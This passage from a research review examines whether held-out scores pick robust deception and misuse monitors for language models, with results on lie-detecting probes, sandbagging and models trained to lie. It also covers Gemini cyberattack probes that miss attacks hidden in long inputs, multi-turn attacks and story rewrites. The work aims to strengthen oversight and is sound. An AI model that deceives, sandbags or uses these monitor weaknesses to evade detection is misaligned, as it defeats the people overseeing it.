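| Sandbagging | The model follows instructions to do badly on some tasks | 375 | 246 | 379 |

GPT-4o marked 38% of the responses as ambiguous, which gives some idea of how uncertain these labels are.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. They also reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2% and left the AUROCs unchanged.

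The probe reads layer 22 of 80. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) picked the same layer in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by scoring candidate layers on role-played deception, which they describe as consistent with the original team's procedure. The original team therefore seems to have chosen the layer for the field's standard deception probe using data that differed from the probe's training data.

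Selecting by held-out score would have led to a different layer. Von Klinski and colleagues usually chose the earliest layer with the highest held-out AUROC. That rule gave layer 4 for this probe and layer 5 for another of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, which was built from the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?"

They compared the layers on models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. In the first test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character. In the second, both true and false answers followed the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed the label.

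| Probe and layer | Separate prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs, layer 4 (held-out choice) | 0.645 | 0.472 |
| Instructed pairs, layer 22 (role-play choice) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Yes/no question, layer 5 (held-out choice) | 0.470 | 0.474 |
| Yes/no question, layer 36 (role-play choice) | 0.196 | 0.655 |

For the main probe, choosing the layer by held-out score lowered AUROC by 0.217 on the first test and made little difference on the second, where both layers were slightly worse than guessing. The yes/no probe did better at the later layer only on the second test. If many layers tie for the top score, the rule of taking the earliest one determines the choice.

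### Small pools with both scores

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B for each of three behaviours and reported AUROC on held-out and new data. Two of the five use the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and the other three use logistic regression.

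The new deception examples were mostly role-play, while the training examples were instructed pairs. The probes for high-stakes conversations were trained on synthetic prompts and tested on real exchanges. The probes for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, were trained on subjects such as geography and translation and tested on arithmetic, using the same template.

| Probe | Deception, held-out | Deception, new | High stakes, held-out | High stakes, new | Sycophancy, held-out | Sycophancy, new |
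|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.696 | 0.885 | 0.687 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, average | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.962 | 0.737 | 0.928 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.571 | 0.968 | 0.686 | 0.975 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.993 | 0.774 | 0.970 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.996 | 0.755 | 0.974 | 0.861 |

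The rank correlation between scores on held-out data and scores on new data is 0.11 for deception, 0.60 for high stakes and 0.90 for sycophancy. Sycophancy, the mildest shift, has the highest correlation, but with five candidates a random ordering would reach 0.60 or more about one time in six.

For deception, three probes tie with a held-out score of 1.000, and the probe with the lowest held-out score comes second on the new data. Picking one of the tied three at random would still beat the pool's average and fall short of the best probe by 0.027 on average. That loss is much smaller than the drop of about 0.3 that the probes share on the new data, which no selection rule could have avoided with these candidates.

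Which probe ranks first also depends on the metric. For sycophancy, the attention probe has the highest held-out detection rate at 1% false positives, 86.5%, just ahead of the last-token difference-of-means probe at 86.2%. On new data, the attention probe catches 5.0% and the difference-of-means probe catches 20.0%, so a developer who chose by held-out detection rate would have picked the much weaker monitor.

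Cooney and colleagues found a clearer change in ranking among three detectors. The first is a probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues'. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations when it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions and looks for a pattern in the answer probabilities. The researchers tuned the detectors on lies induced by prompts, then tested them on the 13 models trained to lie. The table gives medians.

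| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers. A developer who chose by highest AUROC on prompted lies would have deployed the unrelated-questions detector, which came last on trained lies. The Did-You-Lie probe had the lowest AUROC on prompted lies but tied for first on trained lies.

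Training the model to lie is only part of the explanation. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts instead of training to produce the gender-hiding behaviour, the Did-You-Lie probe still worked well but the other two did badly, so those two seem to have trouble with this style of concealment even when it comes from a prompt.

Held-out scores are also harder to compare when probes are trained on different data, because each probe has its own held-out set. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained one probe on instructed deception and another on spontaneous deception, which Llama-3.1-70B produced when a scenario gave it an incentive to deceive without telling it to. The probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 1.000 on its own held-out data and 0.918 on spontaneous deception. The probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.981 on its own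 held-out data and 0.999 on instructed deception.

A developer who chose the probe with the higher score on its own held-out data would pick the instructed probe, which transfers less well. But that probe scores higher mostly because instructed deception is easy to detect. The developer could avoid the mistake by scoring both probes on the same examples.

### Which parts of the activations transfer?

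Yoo and Skapars tried to improve transfer by restricting what a probe could read. They trained on the Roleplaying data, using layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and tested on the three other datasets. Their ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars then described each example's activations by their coordinates along the first 100 principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Probes trained on the target datasets with only these coordinates had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950, so the coordinates contained the information needed to detect deception.

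They searched for the useful components by starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that most improved AUROC on the target data. They took the probe's weights only from the Roleplaying data, used some labelled target examples to choose components, and scored the result on others they had set aside. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average and raised AUROC to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging.

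Neither of two ways to choose these components without target data worked reliably. Choosing those the Roleplaying probe weighted most gave about the same scores as the ordinary probe, and choosing those with the most variance worked only on Insider Trading Confirm, the easiest target. Even choosing those that a target-trained probe weighted most worked poorly, with worse than random results on Sandbagging. A component can separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, and weights learned from role-play would then push the probe's scores the wrong way.

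GPT-5-mini, a language model, did better. For each component, it read the examples at both extremes, described the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It gave a low score to a component that mostly distinguished a flat "no" from an admission, and its highest score, 6, to one that distinguished denying or deflecting from giving specific details.

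Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that scored 6 in two separate runs. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, which closes 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the target-guided search. On Sandbagging, its AUROC was 0.662, which closes 25% of the gap.

These results show that the same training data can produce a much less fragile probe, and that the ordinary probe's weights don't reveal it. We can't tell from them whether selecting by held-out accuracy would reject that probe, because Yoo and Skapars don't report how the restricted probes scored on held-out role-play, and a component's weight doesn't measure the accuracy of a whole probe.

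Yoo and Skapars used the layer with the highest AUROC across domains in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), so their choice of layer had already benefited from shifted data. A developer who had only the Roleplaying data might have picked a different layer and started from a different baseline. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues also tested probes on a larger Llama model, where every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain, but one fell to about 0.28 on other kinds of falsehood.

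### Sixteen types of deception

Different types of deception may also need different probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, wrote instruction pairs for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and partial truth. For concealment, the honest instruction is to be transparent about the basis for claims, and the dishonest one is to hide how the model knows things.

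The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%. The comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so picking a very early layer could still lower AUROC substantially.

They then had a language model write test scenarios for each type. The probe trained for that type ranked among the top three of 16 probes in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. The matching probe also beat one trained with a generic honest/deceptive instruction in 12 cases. Knowing what kind of deception to expect therefore helps, but in half the cases at least three other probes did better than the matching one.

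The team also tested selection with labelled target data on ten existing datasets. They split each dataset in half at random, picked the best of 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other, repeating this ten times. The chosen probe ranked first on the other half 45% of the time (6.25% by chance) and in the top three 67% of the time. The rank correlation between halves averaged 0.69. It was 0.99 on a dataset of instructed lies but 0.20 on one where models stuck to earlier lies and no probe worked well.

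So differences between probes on a given kind of deception are often real, and labelled examples of that kind can reveal them. But the two halves come from the same dataset, so the test doesn't show that the best-scoring probe would do well on a different kind of deception.

The average AUROCs across the ten datasets suggest that it often wouldn't:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest/deceptive instruction | 0.689 |
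| One probe, chosen on 150 examples from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen with its labels | 0.797 |

Using a single option for all ten datasets gained 0.032, while picking the best option for each dataset gained 0.108. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers scored the winners on the same examples they used to pick them. Both choices used data from the evaluation sets, so neither gain measures how well choosing by held-out accuracy on the instructed training pairs would have worked.

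### When no held-out example can reveal the problem

In an extreme case, neither the training data nor held-out data from the same source can be used to distinguish truth from something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival.

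Suppose a developer trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the answer the game requires are the same in every example, so the probe might learn either. With rivals they are always opposite. Reversing every label turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, which means that on conversations with rivals

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1

On a Gemma model that had learned to lie to every rival, such a probe scored 0.006 at detecting the truth at the final layer, and therefore 0.994 at detecting the required answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 at detecting the truth. The model's activations therefore still contained the truth, but the first probe tracked the required answer instead.

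The most direct evidence about selection comes from Jayabahu's comparison of two truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Both were trained on conversations with allies, but under different system prompts. Each scored 100% accuracy on the same held-out conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. More ally examples could not expose the ambiguity, because the two labels match in all of them. This problem goes further than the dataset shortcuts in Fomin's misuse data, where some sources contained both labels.

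Jayabahu points out a related problem with instructed pairs, whose label records the instruction and not whether the model lied. If the model lies in a share *h* of cases after an honest instruction and *d* after a deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree in a share

½[(1 − h) + d]

of cases. With *h* at 2% and *d* at 90%, that is 94%. A probe that recognises instructions perfectly would look like a 94% accurate lie detector.

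von Klinski and colleagues found a similar confusion in existing probes. In one of their tests the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replies either "(13)" or "[11]". Eight of the nine earlier probes they list had AUROCs below 0.4, so they tended to rate the obedient answer as more truthful. The exception, the yes/no probe, scored 0.956 here but ranked answers backwards on other tests.

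The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts plus questions where the instruction required the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the formatting test and 0.976 on characters with the same prompt. A probe trained on similar data without those questions scored 0.105 and 0.885.

In both studies the remedy is to include examples in which truth and obedience conflict. Jayabahu's version needs labelled examples of deception. It also used about twice as much training data, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the labels. The game also states the secret bit in the prompt, but a real monitor often has no such statement.

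### Training on text the model didn't write

Instructed pairs also differ from deployment because a researcher supplies the response. Researchers call such text off-policy, and call text that the monitored model generated itself on-policy. Kirch and colleagues (2026) study the difference in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. Yoo and Skapars cite this paper for the point that probes that score well on familiar data are sometimes unreliable on data that differs from it.

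Natarajan and colleagues trained a generic probe on off-policy facts and tested it on the model's own responses. It averaged 0.689, while probes trained on part of each target dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The gap can't be attributed to off-policy text alone, because the target-trained probes were also trained on the scenarios and kind of deception they were tested on.

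On-policy data can also contain shortcuts. In von Klinski and colleagues' first test, every response came from the model under its own prompt, so the prompt alone revealed the label. The honest answer was also the more probable one in 83% of pairs. On this test, a Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.901 and a probe trained on true and false replies to identical prompts scored 0.906, which would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer either. When the researchers put both answers after the same prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe fell to 0.328, while the other probe barely changed, scoring 0.901.

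None of these studies measures the correlation between held-out and shifted scores across a large candidate pool. Natarajan and colleagues' 2,000 probes would be enough for an estimate, but they report those probes' scores only on examples from the target datasets. Each probe would also need a score on a common held-out set, drawn from the training sources and hard enough that most probes don't tie at 1.000. With 100 independent candidates, a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about 0.2.

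## What happened when Google DeepMind chose probes by validation loss?

Choosing by validation loss helped a little when the candidates differed only in random seed. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained each of their probe designs 100 times and kept the copy with the lowest validation loss. That copy usually did somewhat better on shifted data than a typical copy, but much worse than the best of the 100. When the candidates differed in design, the validation data couldn't show how they handled very long inputs, one of the largest differences between them.

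### How the test worked

The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble ordinary questions from programmers and security staff, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
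| Harmless short questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks hidden in long inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Harmless long inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | No | No | Yes |

Even the shared kinds of prompt came from different distributions. Ordinary requests in the training data came from one Google product, and those in the validation and test data came from another. None of the validation requests involved coding, but all of the test requests did. Because the validation data already differed mildly from the training data, choosing probes by validation loss had a slightly better chance of working here than it would have had with validation data from the training distribution.

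The loss is a weighted average of error rates, so lower is better. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless prompts about security 2. The published test losses fit the formula

test loss = (50F + 5M + 2H) / 57

where F, M and H are the averages of those three error rates over the relevant test sets. A monitor that never flagged anything would have a loss of 5/57, or 0.088. The validation loss depends on only two error rates, false alarms on ordinary short requests and misses on short attacks.

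### A hundred seeds per design

The designs include the averaging, attention and MultiMax probes described earlier. Rolling attention computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. An automated search produced the AlphaEvolve design. The table gives test losses for the seed with the median validation loss, the seed with the lowest validation loss, and the seed with the lowest test loss.

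| Design | Median seed | Chosen seed | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Rolling attention | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Linear, average | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Kramár and colleagues report results by seed for ten designs. The chosen seed's test loss was lower than the median seed's by 0.008 on average, and by 0.003 for the median design. Two designs whose seeds varied widely account for about 70% of the total reduction. Selection reduced the loss for eight designs, left it unchanged for one and slightly increased it for one. This is evidence against the idea that validation loss systematically favours fragile seeds, but the ten designs aren't independent trials, because some are the same trained probes with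 a different final step.

The best seeds would have reduced the loss by 0.021 on average, so choosing by validation loss achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. By the selection formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between validation and test performance. The best attention seed had a test loss of 0.018, lower than any chosen probe's. The winner's curse explains some of that advantage. But misses on long inputs account for 0.015 of the chosen attention probe's loss of 0.035, so some attention seeds may have handled long inputs much better than the chosen one.

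Choosing among seeds often brings only small gains. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of 0.03. In the paper's own experiments on certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the classifier's answer, the corresponding correlation was 0.96 in one case and 0.46 in another. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that the scores of probes that estimate a model's uncertainty vary more between seeds as the distribution shift grows.

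### Attacks hidden in long inputs

The choice of probe design mattered more than the choice of seed. Kramár and colleagues compare a test loss of 0.064 for the median seed of the averaging linear probe with 0.025 for the best design. They put the difference at more than 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed, and it is about five times the average gain. The 0.025 figure already includes seed selection, though, and the lowest loss for a median seed in their table is 0.027. They also identified the best design from test results, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have chosen it by validation loss.

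Much of the difference between designs comes from long inputs. The researchers made these inputs by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

| Design | False alarms, ordinary short requests | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms, long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
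| Attention | 0.3% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |

The attention and MultiMax probes raised false alarms on the same share of ordinary short requests, but failed in opposite ways on long inputs. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, so harmless text can dilute the signs of an attack. For example, if an attack contains 100 revealing tokens, each with 150 times the weight of a harmless token, those tokens have 94% of the total weight when there are 1,000 harmless tokens. With 900,000 harmless tokens, their share falls below 2% and the probe misses the attack.

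MultiMax avoids this dilution because it uses the highest-scoring tokens, but every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10 million scored high enough to trigger the monitor, 0.01% of harmless 1,000-token prompts would cause a false alarm, compared with about 9% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. Rolling attention is a compromise, since it averages over a few neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum.

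The attention and MultiMax probes both have a loss of 0.025 when the two long-input test sets are left out of the formula. When those sets are included, the loss is 0.035 for the attention probe and 0.054 for the MultiMax probe. A larger validation set of short prompts couldn't have revealed that gap.

Jailbreaks also changed the ranking. An early AlphaEvolve design and rolling attention missed similar shares of short attacks (9.3% and 8.6%). When the researchers wrapped such attacks in known jailbreaks, the early AlphaEvolve design missed 42.3% and rolling attention missed 2.4%. But all five designs in the table missed at least a quarter of each of two other kinds of attack: multi-turn attacks and attacks rewritten as stories.

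### Which design would the rule have picked?

Kramár and colleagues don't report each design's validation loss, but we can estimate it by applying the validation weights to their test results for false alarms on ordinary short requests and misses on short attacks. Across the 12 designs trained without long inputs, the rank correlation between this short-prompt loss and the loss on the other seven test sets is about 0.56.

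An AlphaEvolve design has the lowest short-prompt loss, and its overall test loss of 0.025 is practically the best in the pool. On this estimate, the rule would have worked, but the search that produced that design had used long inputs. Without the two AlphaEvolve designs, a variant of rolling attention has the lowest short-prompt loss, and its test loss is 0.045. Two other designs have short-prompt losses so close to it that chance could have changed the order, and their test losses are 0.035 and 0.025. The rule would have rejected the worst designs but chosen among the plausible ones almost at random.

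In an appendix, the researchers compared the designs without a deliberate shift. They trained them on public datasets about ethics, news and truthfulness, using activations from Google's Gemma-2 9B, and tested them on data from the same distributions. The plain attention probe tied for first with AlphaEvolve, at a median AUROC of 0.983. The design with the lowest loss on the cyberattack test came eighth of ten. The rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.13, but nine of the ten designs had AUROCs within 0.014 of each other on the public datasets. The language model, task and metric also differed between the tests, so the shift isn't the only possible cause of the different rankings.

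### The effect of the loss weights

The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 in the validation loss, then raised it to 5 because the lower weight appeared to produce very high miss rates. Their results for the lower weight show that a probe can have a low loss and still miss many attacks.

With a weight of 1, the attention probe has the third-lowest test loss of the 12 probes, slightly lower than AlphaEvolve's, even though it misses 92% of attacks in long inputs and 60% of multi-turn attacks. The averaging linear probe misses every attack in long inputs, yet has a lower loss than MultiMax. A monitor that never flagged anything would have a loss of 1/53, or 0.019, which is lower than that of five of the 12 probes. With a weight of 5, such a monitor would have a lower loss than only two.

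The test prompts are the same, but the new weights change both the thresholds and how much each kind of error counts. A developer who used the lower weight could select a monitor that misses most long attacks, even if the validation set included long inputs.

### Searching through 2,500 designs

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, using the highest-scoring ones as examples for the next round. Kramár and colleagues gave it a simple attention probe, and it generated and scored about 2,500 designs. This selects much more strongly than choosing among a few designs, because each round builds on the best designs from earlier rounds.

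The search minimised the highest of several weighted error rates. According to the appendix, the weights were:

- 200 for false alarms on ordinary short requests
- 40 for false alarms on long inputs
- 6.7 for false alarms on harmless prompts about security
- 4 for missed attacks, both short and long

Under these weights, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on ordinary requests counts as much as missing 5% of attacks. Only the highest weighted error counts, so excellent results on short prompts can't offset missing most long attacks. (According to the main text, the search excluded false alarms on long inputs, which conflicts with the appendix, but both include long attacks.) The search arrived at MultiMax-like designs on its own.

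During the search, test error fell about halfway from the attention probe's level to a perfect probe's. The gain was smaller in the final evaluation, where the researchers retrained the design on different data and used the later loss weights. AlphaEvolve's test loss in that evaluation was 28% lower than the attention probe's. The researchers think a large early improvement in the search came partly from lucky seeds, and they reduced this noise by scoring each design with several seeds.

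Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for writing jailbreaks. In early runs, it sometimes produced extremely long jailbreaks that crashed the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. The researchers recommend tracking extra metrics that the search doesn't optimise.

Searches in other fields can produce large gaps between validation and test results. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for ways to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on the six models used for validation fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while on a withheld seventh model it rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Six models are a very small validation set, so a search validated on thousands of prompts should overfit less.

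*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which AI agents competed in machine-learning contests. Choosing each agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to using the same validation data for both the search and the final choice. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests another cause but doesn't test it: agents validate their entries in different ways, which would make the scores hard to compare.

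*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tries to explain why heavy reuse of validation data causes little overfitting in ordinary machine-learning research, even though it could in principle cause a lot. But it assumes that the training and validation data come from the same distribution as the data the model will eventually face. A search can avoid overfitting its validation examples and still produce a monitor that fails on long inputs, if none of those examples are long.

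### How far the result can be trusted

These results come from one study of one kind of misuse, and the probes were tested only on what users send, not on the model's replies. The error bars are wide. The researchers estimated how often one design would beat another if they trained 100 new seeds of each and chose by validation loss. Rolling attention would beat plain attention more than 99% of the time, but AlphaEvolve only 51% of the time. This is strong evidence that some designs handle this mix of shifts better than others, but the order of the leading designs is very uncertain.

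Some of the test sets are small. Every published false-alarm rate on harmless multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 conversations. The miss rates on attacks in long inputs are consistent with a total of 231 attacks. That is enough to distinguish a probe that misses 88% from one that misses 0.4%, but not a miss rate of 3% from one of 5%.

The researchers also used test results to pick their final design, rolling attention. They chose it because it clearly beat the older designs on test loss and had narrower error bars than a variant with a slightly lower loss. Their experiment therefore tests how well validation loss works for choosing seeds, but not for choosing the final design.

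## Would choosing by the worst group find better monitors?

In image and text classification, choosing models by their accuracy on the worst group finds far less fragile ones than choosing by average accuracy, as long as the validation data contain enough labelled examples of the groups where models tend to fail. Nobody seems to have tested this on deception probes, and the evidence for other monitors is indirect. A simpler version needs no group labels, but it mostly corrects for class imbalance.

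Under worst-group selection, a developer scores every candidate separately on each group and deploys the one whose lowest score is highest. Take two invented misuse monitors and 1,000 validation messages in which alarming words usually accompany harm:

| Group | Messages | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 450 | 100% | 94% |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 50 | 60% | 90% |
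| Harmless, alarming words | 50 | 80% | 90% |
| Harmless, no alarming words | 450 | 100% | 94% |
| Average over all messages | 1,000 | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| Worst group | | 60% | 90% |

Choosing by average accuracy would select A, and choosing by worst-group accuracy would select B. If alarming words became equally common in harmful and harmless messages, the four groups would be the same size, and A would score 85% and B 92%.

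Accuracy on any mix of groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst one. B will therefore score at least 90% however the proportions change. That guarantee fails if the messages within a group change, or if a new group appears.

Worst-group selection also works in the two-feature model described earlier, where the monitor that relied most on the shortcut (w = 1) had the best held-out score. In about 7% of that model's harmful messages, the shortcut wrongly indicates that the message is harmless. On these messages, the monitor with w = 0 scores 93.3%, the one with w = 0.5 scores 89.6% and the one with w = 1 scores 84.0%. Worst-group selection therefore picks w = 0, which was the best of the three under both shifts. If the data never change, this choice lowers accuracy by 5 points.

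### The selection rule matters more than the training method

Researchers first used worst-group accuracy mainly as a target for training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. In the Waterbirds data, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on its worst group.

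At first the new method made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, so no group had much loss left to reduce. The method worked once the researchers stopped training early or, for images, added a strong penalty on large weights.

Their results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, show how badly average accuracy can rank a pool of models. The task is to tell whether a person is blond, and blond men make up less than 1% of the training photos.

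| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

The model with the highest average accuracy scores 4 points above the model with the lowest, but its accuracy on the worst group is 50 points lower.

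Labelling the group of every training example takes a lot of work, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't require it. The method trains a first model briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong, which come disproportionately from the groups where the shortcut fails. It then trains a second model with those examples repeated many times.

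This method still needs group labels on the validation set to tune its settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned it by worst-group accuracy, it reached 86.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 81.1% on the worst group in CelebA. When they tuned it by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% and 40.6%. Two other methods that train without group labels lost between 14 and 53 points in the same comparison. Tuning by average accuracy typically led to weaker regularization and longer training.

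In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured the same effect for seven training methods on four datasets, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, then again by average accuracy.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, chosen by worst group | Chosen by average accuracy |
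|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Discard examples until classes are equal | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweight classes | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweight groups | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Discard examples until groups are equal | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Train for the worst group | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Ordinary training, when chosen by the worst group, scores higher than every method in the last column. A team with limited group labels should therefore use them for the validation set first, as Idrissi and colleagues also conclude.

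These gains are probably larger than a typical developer would see. Researchers use the four datasets because they know that ordinary models fail on some group in them, and they know which attribute to label. The worst group in the test data is also one of the groups in the validation data, so choosing by the worst group optimises what the test measures.

### A version without group labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. They compared rules for deciding when to stop training if nobody has labelled the groups. One rule used worst-class accuracy, which for a monitor is the lower of its accuracies on harmful and harmless examples. They also used an oracle, which stopped each run when worst-group accuracy on the test data was highest.

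The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with the oracle, on the six datasets that the researchers treat as representative:

| Dataset | Share of rarer class | Overall accuracy | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes (hospital notes) | 9.5% | 19.9 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 10% | 30.9 | 10.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
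| CelebA | 15% | 18.6 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | 17.5% | 13.7 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 40% | 5.1 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 43.5% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Average | | 15.0 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Over all 12 datasets, the average losses are 10.2 points for overall accuracy, 6.7 for AUROC, 3.4 for balanced accuracy and 2.4 for worst-class accuracy.

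Choosing by worst-class accuracy works mainly because it avoids models that neglect the rarer class. In CheXpert, a model that always predicted the more common class would be 90% accurate overall, but its worst-class accuracy would be zero. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes, corrects only for this class imbalance. It achieves roughly nine tenths of the gain that worst-class accuracy makes over overall accuracy, with 12.3 of the 13.2 points on the six datasets and 6.8 of the 7.8 points on all 12.

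The gain also varies across datasets in line with this explanation. Choosing on worst-class accuracy beats choosing on overall accuracy by an average of 13.7 points on the six datasets with the most unequal classes, and by 1.4 points on the five where the classes are nearly equal.

AUROC isn't affected by class proportions either, but it still lost 8.4 points. A likely reason is that it ignores the threshold. A model can rank examples well while its default threshold puts much of the rarer class on the wrong side. This matters less for a monitor, because developers set its threshold separately.

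Worst-class accuracy detects shortcuts poorly when the group that exposes them is a small part of its class. Blond men are 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training photos, so a model could misclassify all of them and still be 94% accurate on blond people. Among the six datasets, choosing by worst-class accuracy lost the most on CelebA. It lost even more, 6.9 points, on a separate set of X-rays that Yang and colleagues had combined from two hospitals so that the hospital usually predicted the diagnosis. Choosing by overall accuracy lost 8.2 points there.

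In the two-feature model, which is an extreme case, harmful and harmless messages are mirror images, so each monitor is equally accurate on both classes and its worst-class accuracy equals its overall accuracy. Choosing by worst-class accuracy would therefore pick w = 1, the most fragile monitor.

### Missing groups and false alarms

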